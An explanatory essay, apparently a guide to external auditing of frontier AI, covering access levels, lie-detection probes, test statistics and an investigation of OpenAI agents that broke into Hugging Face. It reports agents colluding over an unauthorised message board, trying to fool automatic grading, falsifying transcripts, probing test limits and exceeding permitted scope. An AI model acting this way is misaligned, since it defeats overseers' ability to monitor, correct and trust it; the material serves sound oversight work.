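The second task was to catch a developer who cheats the auditor. When the auditor sends a query, the developer returns the model's response to a different input, chosen to reverse the answer while keeping the model about as confident. Goyal and colleagues measure performance on this task by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen manipulated answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1.

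When the auditor saw only the final output, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of data or compute. Access to the underlying scores raised it by 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. Full access therefore brought the average AUROC to about 0.69, which made detection possible but far from reliable. Beyond about 100 queries per model, more data helped little.

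Cen and Alur argued that black-box audits have the advantage of showing how a system behaves in practice. That holds only if the answers come from the system being audited, and in this experiment an auditor could not confirm this from the outputs alone. But the classifiers in the experiment answered only yes or no. A language model's reply contains much more information, so a reply to a different question would usually be easy to spot. With language models, a more realistic worry is that a developer sends the auditor's queries to a better-behaved version of the model, which the experiment did not test.

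For the third task, lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions. The table shows the average AUROC.

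| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one hidden layer and 100 transcripts did slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer nearest the output, and each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. These figures are averages, and results differed widely between models. Probes that used only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, and on Mistral enough extra data could make up for the missing layers.

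The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one new kind, in which the model chose a different answer under pressure than in neutral conditions, they scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts usually made the probes slightly worse at detecting new kinds of lies, and so did more access for some kinds, possibly because the probes were learning the peculiarities of the lies in their training set. An auditor who reports that a probe found no deception should therefore say which kinds it had learned to detect.

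Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and developers could bargain over all the resources together. In a fairness audit, the auditor could drop a request for the model's internals in return for more queries. In a search for lies, the auditor could ask for a single layer near the output, a far smaller concession than the weights. If the auditor suspects that yes-or-no answers have been manipulated, extra queries won't help, however many the developer offers.

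The exact exchange rates should not go into a contract. The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five numbers as input. The largest probe had 200,000 parameters, so the finding that compute matters little for detecting lies is no evidence about how much compute it takes to run an AI agent for days to see what it can do. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, and an auditor seldom has a labelled set of lies from an unreleased model. The experiments did not cover fine-tuning, weights or training data, so they cannot explain why the teams in the 2025 game succeeded. Each score is only a minimum, because a better method might score higher with the same resources.

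### Matching the access to the question

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI turns the AI Act's duties for such models into specific commitments. It provides for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define "appropriate". In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels to fill this gap. Each level covers the model, information about it, and time.

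Access Level 1 (AL1) gives the evaluator more than ordinary black-box access. It includes earlier checkpoints, a "helpful-only" version without the training that makes a model refuse, the raw reasoning text, and the ability to switch off the input and output filters. The developer also supplies the system prompt (its standing instructions to the model), a list of safeguards and basic facts about the training data. AL2 adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model's words are sampled, the probabilities of those words, and the filters' results. AL3 adds activations, gradients and the filters themselves, along with full internal test reports and transcripts.

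Charnock and colleagues match these levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the evaluation. This is their reading of the Code, and they admit others could read it differently. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues build that into AL1 and AL2. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a week or less.

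The table combines these levels with the experimental results above.

| Question | Least access that could answer it | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Does the released product ever do this harmful thing? | A customer account, if the answer is yes | Below AL1 |
| Does the system treat two groups differently? | Outputs, with a large allowance of queries | AL1 |
| What can the model do without its safeguards? | A helpful-only version with the filters off and the reasoning text visible | AL1 |
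| Could someone bring back a suppressed ability by retraining? | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | AL2 |
| Did the model refuse, or did a filter step in? | The filters' verdict on each prompt and reply | AL2 |
| Is the model telling a known kind of lie? | Activations from one layer near the output | Part of AL3 |
| Does the model have an objective or trigger that nobody has described? | Weights and training data, with no guarantee even then | AL3 or more |
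| Did the company run its tests as it says? | Internal reports and transcripts, with little access to the model | AL3 for information only |

Casper and colleagues use "outside-the-box" for the access in the last row, which covers code, documents, training data and internal results. An auditor arguing over access to the weights can easily neglect it, even where transcripts matter more, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol's score. Documents can also save compute by giving the auditor the settings needed to fine-tune a model well. Developers find these settings through weeks or months of experiments, which the auditor would otherwise have to repeat.

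Charnock and colleagues seem to contradict Goyal and colleagues in doubting that different kinds of access can replace one another. Their example is a backdoor, which is very hard to find by querying a model, even with all of its training data. But they accept that deeper access can partly make up for a short evaluation, since an auditor who sees word probabilities needs fewer samples to get a precise result. The two papers mostly agree about any specific question, because deeper access can make up for less testing on some questions, while others need information that no amount of querying will provide.

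The labels are unreliable. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues place it higher, in a category that lets an auditor run any process on the model but not copy it. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopts the AL1 to AL3 scale but moves raw reasoning text from AL1 to AL2. A developer could therefore keep a promise of "AL1 access" while withholding the reasoning text. An agreement should instead list each function the auditor will get.

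### What developers fear, and how much of it is justified

Developers object to deeper access mainly because somebody might steal the weights, rivals might learn trade secrets, and users' private data might leak. The most systematic treatment of the security risks is a report that Hurel and colleagues wrote for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops in late 2025. They drew on 39 experts, some from frontier developers, and Google supported the project. They rate how much each type of access contributes to seven kinds of security failure and to the use of a model as a weapon.

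Every type of access carries some risk. Even someone who can only send queries might train a copycat model on the answers (distillation), and the report rates query access as a medium contributor to model theft. It rates read access to the model's internals as a high contributor. It also gives access to training data a high rating, because the data could help a rival rebuild the model's abilities. Write access, which lets someone alter the model, is the riskiest type because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. These ratings are expert judgements, which the report calls indicative.

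Few of the incidents in the report involve safety auditors. The closest was in February 2023, when Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers and the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. This is a good reason not to send weights to auditors, but an auditor can work with a model's internals without holding a copy. Another incident in the report involves an insider, a former Google employee charged with stealing AI secrets. Casper and colleagues suspect that employees may be a greater danger to trade secrets than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers.

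The objection is stronger for stolen passwords and access keys, which the report treats as a threat at every level of access. The stolen METR key shows that auditors are vulnerable to such theft. The remedies are ordinary security measures, such as hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, and monitoring for unusual use.

Researchers disagree about how risky it is to let auditors fine-tune a model. Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks and clearly feasible for developers. Hurel and colleagues count it as write access, their riskiest category. Much of this disagreement goes away if the auditor fine-tunes an isolated copy, as the RUSI report recommends, because the changes then can't reach the model customers use. But a copy retrained to be dangerous could still do harm if it leaked, so the developer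 has good reason to keep it on its own machines and delete it afterwards.

Privacy is a particular problem for the kind of audit that O'Neil favours, because records of how a system treated real people are also those people's data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can work out an individual's details from them. The noise makes the results less precise, and the auditor has to trust that it has not hidden a real difference.

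### Secure access and what it leaves to trust

The simplest safeguard is a secure room at the developer's offices, where the auditor can work flexibly with the real model and the weights never leave the building. Casper and colleagues cite the precedent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 nuclear inspectors from about 80 countries. Tlaie and Farrell also preferred on-site work, but in March 2025 they thought it was not yet feasible because no global body had the authority to arrange it and governments might fear espionage. Voluntary arrangements, including METR's at Anthropic, have since gone ahead without such a body. The developer still supplies the machine, files and logs in such a room, so the auditor has to trust that the model provided is the one in use and that nobody has removed anything from the records. The developer can also watch what the auditor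 looks for.

Auditors can also send code to the developer instead of visiting. In a system Casper and colleagues describe, the auditor gets complete access to a mock model and mock data, writes and debugs the tests there, and submits them to run on the real model. The developer's machines return only the results. This suits auditors who can't travel, and it can support many white-box methods. It is less flexible than working on site, because the auditor can't follow up a surprising result immediately. Some combinations of harmless-looking outputs would also allow someone to reconstruct parts of the model, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes when a developer refuses a request on security grounds. The auditor has to trust that the developer ran the code unchanged, on the right model, and returned everything it produced.

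A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, reduces that trust. It is a protected area inside a computer chip that shields its code and data even from the machine's operator. A developer could load its model and an auditor could load a secret test without either seeing what the other had loaded. This would also stop developers from training on the test questions. Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising way to protect such inputs, but didn't know whether they could handle models with billions of parameters. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues still thought that tools of this kind would probably need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before anyone could rely on them at scale. The auditor also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and well-resourced attackers can sometimes infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

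Cryptography could in principle further reduce the need for trust. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted data, so an auditor could test a model while it stays encrypted. Tlaie and Farrell judged it far from ready for modern language models. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the auditor that a statement about the model is true, for example that it passed a certain test, without revealing anything else about the model. As of 2025, researchers had yet to show that such proofs work for the largest models. Even a perfect proof would establish only that the developer had calculated the result correctly, so the auditor would still have to judge whether the test measured the right thing.

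None of these methods shows whether the auditor examined the model that people use. Tlaie and Farrell suggest checking a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if the file does. Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but an auditor who sees only one file has nothing to compare it with. The developer would also have to record each version's hash when it deploys that version, in a log it can't later rewrite. Someone could still lie about which file is running, but the lie would be a specific statement on record that an insider or a later inspection could expose.

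## Working out the compute, time and staff a check needs

An auditor with access to the right model still has to decide how many tests to run, how long each should last and who will read the results. The budget limits which conclusions the auditor can support, and the auditor can estimate most of that budget before signing an agreement.

### What a clean result costs

Since $n$ clean tests leave room for a failure rate of up to about $3/n$, an auditor who wants to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below some value $p$ needs this many:

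$$n \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table shows this at two illustrative costs per test. The lower, $5, is an invented figure for a short task. The higher, $168, is the median cost of a run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that a model tries to break into.

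| Claim about the failure rate | Clean tests needed | Cost at $5 each | Cost at $168 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | $1,500 | about $50,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $15,000 | about $500,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $150,000 | about $5 million |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | $15 million | about $500 million |

Even at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a model that answers ten million requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day.

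A single failure raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7, so the auditor would need about 47,000 tests to support "below 1 in 10,000". A developer that patches the failure and reports the other 29,999 tests as clean is claiming more than its tests support.

Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much cheaper. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the model, with its safeguards off, solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. If its true success rate were below 78%, it would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of solving all 12. At the median price, the 12 runs cost about $2,000.

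An auditor can learn much less from a short series of failed attempts. A model that fails ten times out of ten may still have a success rate of up to 26%, and a real attacker can keep trying. On an easier range, UK AISI recorded three successes in ten attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

A critic needs only one counterexample to refute a claim that a model never fails in a certain way, but has to find it first. If the failure occurs once in 10,000 random prompts, a critic who can run 3,000 has only a 26% chance of seeing it. Critics do better by choosing their prompts, and one who already suspects which subject or language causes the failure might need only a dozen. But finding a failure that way doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter it.

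Many disputes are about a rate in the middle of the range, such as the 48% of cases in which GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its permitted scope in OpenAI's test. Measuring a rate like that to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 independent runs, and halving that margin takes about 1,500.

Auditors can often save compute by stopping a test early. Evaluators usually fix the number of runs in advance, which wastes compute on questions that a few runs have already settled. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops where it is precise or stable enough. *Knowing When to Stop* reports tests of a method of this kind on evaluations such as 200 questions asked ten times each. Across nine settings, the method removed between 57% and 97% of the planned trials and reached equivalent overall conclusions. *Stop Guessing When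 to Stop Testing* (Arviv, 2026) reports an 80% saving in one example, on a public ranking of models that handle images as well as text.

These methods help little with claims that failures are very rare. After 6,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000, and a stronger claim needs more tests. Auditors also shouldn't improvise early stopping by checking the score after every run and quitting when it looks right, because the usual confidence intervals aren't valid for tests stopped that way.

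An auditor can run out of time before running out of money. If each run takes five hours, as in Constantin's headline, 30,000 runs in sequence would take 17 years. To finish within the European Code of Practice's 20 business days, the auditor would have to keep about 220 runs going at once, day and night. A usage cap could prevent that even if the developer paid for everything, so an auditor should work out the rate of use it needs and request that along with the credits.

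### Runs that are not independent

The formula assumes that each test is an independent draw from the situations the claim covers. To save effort, auditors often write a few hundred prompts and run each one many times, which breaks this assumption. If a prompt about an obscure chemical makes the model fail, it will probably do so repeatedly, while a hundred runs of a harmless prompt add almost no information after the first few.

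Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. With $n$ runs in total and $m$ runs of each prompt, the number of independent tests they are worth is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ measures how alike the results are for runs of the same prompt, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If 300 prompts are run 100 times each and $\rho$ is 0.1, the 30,000 runs are worth about 2,750 independent tests. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are worth about 600, which is enough to support a failure rate below 1 in 200, rather than the 1 in 10,000 that 30,000 independent tests could support.

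An auditor who has seen no failures also can't estimate $\rho$, because every result is the same. It is safer to count prompts and ignore the repeats. The 300 prompts then support "below 1 in 100", and the other 29,700 runs add nothing the auditor can rely on. So when a system card lists thousands of clean runs, a critic should ask how many different tasks they came from, counting light rewordings of one prompt as a single task.

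Failures do cluster in practice. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI looked at which test tasks the agents had discussed with one another without permission. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. An auditor who sampled mainly from the other 700 could have seen many clean runs and been misled.

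Runs can also affect one another directly. OpenAI meant those agents to work alone, and anyone counting them as separate trials would have assumed they did. Once agents exchange messages, one agent's idea can change what hundreds of others do. Shared storage, credentials and software servers all make this possible, so an auditor should find out what the runs shared before counting them.

### Why a poor auditor leans towards "safe"

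More runs reduce random error. They don't help with an error that always points the same way, which is what weak elicitation produces.

Suppose that a skilled attacker could get a model to complete a dangerous task 30% of the time, but that an auditor with basic prompts and a small budget would succeed only 1% of the time. After 100 runs, there is a 37% chance that the auditor would have seen no successes and would report a rate below 3%. After 30,000 runs, the auditor would have measured the 1% rate very precisely. Both results would be correct for the auditor's set-up but far too low for the attacker's.

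AISI has found this bias in its own field. Its *Optimal stopping* page cites an earlier finding that tests with a fixed budget can systematically underestimate what frontier agents can do, especially the newer ones. On the easier cyber range, the institute plotted how many of the attack's 32 steps each model completed against the number of tokens it had used (tokens are the word fragments by which companies measure and bill the use of a model). Some runs went up to 100 million tokens, but even a government institute has to choose between many short runs and a few long ones. For three older models, it made 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five up to 100 million. If all five runs failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%.

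The bias also affects tests of safeguards, since an unskilled attacker finds fewer ways around them. It can affect tests of a model's conduct too. OpenAI found that the longer a model worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe the limits of its test environment, so an auditor who can do only short runs will miss some misbehaviour.

Outsiders with few resources are better placed to refute safety claims than to confirm them. If an auditor with little money and average skill gets a model to do something dangerous, better-equipped people can presumably do it too. If the same auditor finds nothing, the result mostly reflects the auditor's limits. A developer that cites a small outside team's clean result as reassurance is using the weaker of these two kinds of evidence.

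An auditor can at least make the bias visible by publishing the score at several levels of spending. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the final figure is a minimum. If it levelled off long before, a bigger budget for the same method would probably have changed little, although a better method still might. The auditor can also ask for the developer's best prompts and tools, which the developer can share with almost no effort.

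Developers can fairly object when an auditor brings out an ability through effort that no criminal could afford. That objection doesn't hold at $168 a run, which almost anyone can pay.

### Six days at OpenAI

A check needs different amounts of compute, time and staff when the evidence already exists and the checkers only have to read it. The best-documented example followed the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI's agents organised over an unauthorised message board during a test of their hacking ability.

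Three outsiders examined the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, who was on contract to METR. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms, data and weaknesses of the inquiry in unusual detail.

They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question.

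The agreement excluded any assessment of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the company's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. It also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. Those last three topics were on a list of questions for such inquiries that METR had published the day before. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes how much wider METR thought an investigation should be.

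OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the material dated from 7 July onwards. OpenAI itself reported that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise its systems after 13 July.

As usual, METR took no payment, but the free credits it used for GPT-5.6 Sol were worth roughly $400,000, about a twentieth of its 2025 budget. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, but the investigators were free to describe the scope and terms of their work. The report begins with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

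The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received the agents' raw reasoning text, but they couldn't query the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't do the obvious experiment of rerunning the model under slightly different conditions to see whether it behaved the same way.

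### How more data changed the findings

The investigators were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI invited them back twice, and they had more to work with each time.

| Dates on site | Transcripts | Entries from the message board | Token limit per minute | What the investigators could say afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | About 150,000, then the full 1.2 million late on the last day | 40 million | Nothing with confidence |
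| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | 180 million | What kinds of message the agents sent, but not how sophisticated their teamwork was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | 1.2 million | 400 million | The sequence of events, who organised the work, and that agents had tampered with records |

Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files. Put together, they came to just over 70,000 messages and files.

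In early August the investigators had a set of transcripts that OpenAI had assembled by searching for signs of the break-in, but they didn't know how much the set left out. They checked this with little effort by drawing 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to trace each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those.

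Fifteen messages is a tiny sample. OpenAI later searched harder and traced six of them, then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. Within days it offered a much larger set of transcripts, which it had selected by a simple text search for agents that used the message board. The investigators then drew another 100 messages and could link 99 to an agent whose transcript they had, which supports an estimate of at least 95% coverage.

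Other auditors can copy this check if they have two separate records of the same events, such as messages and transcripts, so that a sample from one can reveal gaps in the other. Developers would find the result hard to dispute because they can repeat the check themselves, as OpenAI did.

Some transcripts were missing, and the investigators did not discover until mid-August that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of those they did have. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, dates the discovery to the second-to-last day of the inquiry. The alterations were small and fairly obvious tests, but they meant that the evidence was not entirely reliable, and an earlier automated search for deception had missed them. Greenblatt wrote that the team reached a decent understanding of many of the main findings only on the final day. If the inquiry had ended after two days as planned,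 its report would have contained none of this.

The investigators also concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic marking worked so that they could fool it. The usual explanation had been that the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. Cotra had begun with that assumption, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, acknowledged that it had been getting this wrong since the first reports.

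### Using AI models as audit staff

Three people could not have read the material themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens. Even if the average was only two million, or about 1.5 million words, reading one transcript at 250 words a minute would take 100 hours, and reading all 1,300 would take one person more than 70 working years.

So the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They ran twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, and had more copies of the model study the results and write them up. The investigators then read the passages the model picked out and a few chosen at random. The $400,000 works out at roughly $300 a transcript, more than AISI's median price for running a whole attack on Zero Energy.

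At first, the model's safety filters interfered with the investigation because the material was about hacking. OpenAI switched them off for the investigators, who called this crucial. The filters might stop an outsider with an ordinary account from using the model to read similar evidence.

The quality of the work was mixed. One copy of the model left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The copies produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often failed to highlight what mattered most. The investigators didn't have time to read much of the output from several of the searches, including one about how agents evaded security checks. They believed that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided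 most of the errors.

GPT-5.6 Sol also had something like a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of it. The investigators found that its summaries often adopted the point of view of the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first copy may have made the behaviour sound too worrying.

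They saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but said they might not have noticed if it had. Sloan raises the same concern in *Digital pantograph*, imagining a model that reads 1.2 million messages about related models and dishonestly reports that it found nothing. Sloan also objects that even an honest model answers the questions people give it, whereas a person who reads the documents also comes away with new questions. The late discovery of the altered transcripts partly supports this, because the team added a search for tampering only after following up the results of an earlier search.

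Wijk and colleagues were less confident in their understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also said they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time they had without AI. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation" and warned that the difficulty of understanding incidents seems to be growing faster than AI's ability to help.

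Auditors can reduce some of these risks by having a model from another company read at least a sample of the same transcripts, since two unrelated models are less likely to miss the same things or favor the same party. Auditors can also plant known examples among the transcripts to measure how many the model misses. If it finds all 30 planted cases, its miss rate for cases of that kind is probably below 10%. The investigators knew that their search for altered transcripts had missed some, so they reported 96 as a minimum, but without a measured miss rate nobody can tell how many more there were. People should also read some transcripts from start to finish, chosen at random rather than by the model.

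These precautions take money and time, and they were hard to fit into six days. But a team that plans to delegate its reading should also budget for checking the reader.

### Two reports on one incident

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It was 37 pages long, while the outsiders' report was 91 (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI covered a far longer period, from May to late July, and used evidence the outsiders never had. It reviewed millions of runs from training and testing, and found that cheating and attempts to probe the test environment had increased during training. It also admitted missing warnings. On 27 June, for instance, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about a run of the same hacking test, and the staff on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped.

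For a regulator, these may be the most important facts in either report, because they concern why the behaviour arose and why nobody stopped it. The outside investigators' agreement didn't cover checking these or OpenAI's other claims, and they didn't see its report before it came out. OpenAI says it used its own advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

The two reports don't always agree. OpenAI wrote that its agents had gone to Hugging Face looking for solutions to their tasks, an explanation the outsiders had rejected. OpenAI also said that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered passages in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors read different records from the ones the investigators received, but neither report explains this.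 A court or regulator could usefully ask OpenAI whether the records were different.

The reports agree that the agents made little effort to deceive people, as opposed to automatic checks. This is reassuring, but the outsiders relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and they couldn't rule out stronger examples of agents deceiving people.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI had left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2026), was disappointed with OpenAI's report, which mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture. Mowshowitz was much more impressed with the outsiders' report, which was narrower but contained more new information.

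### Whether it set a good precedent

Critics objected to the terms more than to the work. OpenAI chose the period, agreed on the questions, and supplied the transcripts and the model used to read them. It could also cut the text and decline to invite the same people next time. Critics argued that nobody in most industries would call an inquiry on those terms independent, yet OpenAI got the good publicity of an independent inquiry. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) noted that the outsiders had covered only a small part of the episode.

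The investigators partly confirmed the worry about future invitations. They wrote that they had been aware throughout of the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders, and that this had influenced judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They still stood by their conclusions.

They also said the exercise set an "excellent precedent". No developer was required to provide this kind of access, but OpenAI gave them access while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, raised the usage limits tenfold and kept adding data when they pointed out gaps.

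The investigators have a good case on data. An outside team showed that the evidence it had was incomplete, and the developer checked the calculation and supplied most of what was missing, which changed the conclusions. The critics are more persuasive on scope, because the agreed questions were about what the agents did and left OpenAI as the only source on its own conduct. The good part of the precedent is also fragile, because nearly everything that made the report valuable came from two return visits that OpenAI did not have to offer.

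## Agreeing terms with the developer on independence and publication

An auditor who wants to count on return visits, more data or freedom to publish has to get them in writing. Readers also need to know the terms, because a company can call an auditor independent even if the company's lawyers had to approve the report.

### What developers promised and what they agreed

On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar promise.

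Anthropic has done more to keep its promise. On 15 October 2026 it announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

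OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the assessors published their own accounts of the terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main terms |
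|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports, restricted conversations with staff |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, nothing published about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access |
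| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, and Goodfire will publish some of what it learns |

OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Unlike the others, Goodfire's pilot resembles hiring extra specialists more than letting someone contest OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, though it may still make the models safer.

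None of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. OpenAI and Transluce do intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details. But the lack of a standard doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less access than Anthropic did a month earlier.

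### The Forum's conditions and the clauses they imply

The AI Evaluator Forum proposed five minimum conditions on 18 September. Companies should use evaluators that they neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with them, and whose pay doesn't depend on the findings. They should embed several organisations with different expertise. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and should be able to speak to companies' boards without the companies filtering what they say. Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome conclusions. Evaluators should have the same access as companies' highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

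The Forum also has a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions that an auditor and a developer can adopt. The letter lists METR's Frontier Risk Report, a Transluce evaluation on mental health and SecureBio's principles as early uses. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. This doesn't necessarily mean the pilot will meet every condition, because an auditor can use the standard to disclose where its terms fall short.

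The table restates these ideas as clauses of an agreement. Few agreements are fully public, so the last column lists signs a reader can look for in the auditor's report.

| Clause | Weak form | Strong form | What a reader can look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The developer picks the models and questions | The auditor can follow a concern anywhere in the company | A list of what the audit left out |
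| Access | The developer decides on each request | The auditor gets what the company's own risk assessors get | A record of requests and refusals |
| Choice of staff | The developer can reject anyone | The developer can object only on stated grounds | Whether it rejected anyone, and why |
| Payment | The developer pays and decides on renewal | The money comes from a source the developer doesn't control | The auditor's funding policy and its other business with the developer |
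| Compute | Free credits, under a cap the developer can change | Enough capacity for the planned tests, fixed in advance | Credits used, rate limits and tests left undone |
| Redaction | The developer can remove anything non-public | The developer can remove only listed kinds of secret, by a deadline | A statement of whether the conclusions depend on removed material |
| Publication | The developer can veto the report | The auditor publishes whatever it concludes | A note about approval or veto, sometimes in small print |
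| Disputes | The developer's contact person has the last word | The auditor can go to the board or an outside mediator | Whether the auditor used that route, and what happened |
| Retaliation | No protection | Protection from lawsuits, and funding that survives a bad report | How long the agreement lasts, and who decides on the next one |

If a report doesn't mention a clause, readers should assume the weak form of it until the auditor confirms otherwise, because auditors who win good terms have good reason to disclose them.

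### Scope and access

An audit can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it happens. An auditor may study a company's best-known product while a riskier model runs internally. The company may change a model's filters and tools after the auditor has tested it. A model that behaves well in a chat window may cause harm once someone connects it to other software.

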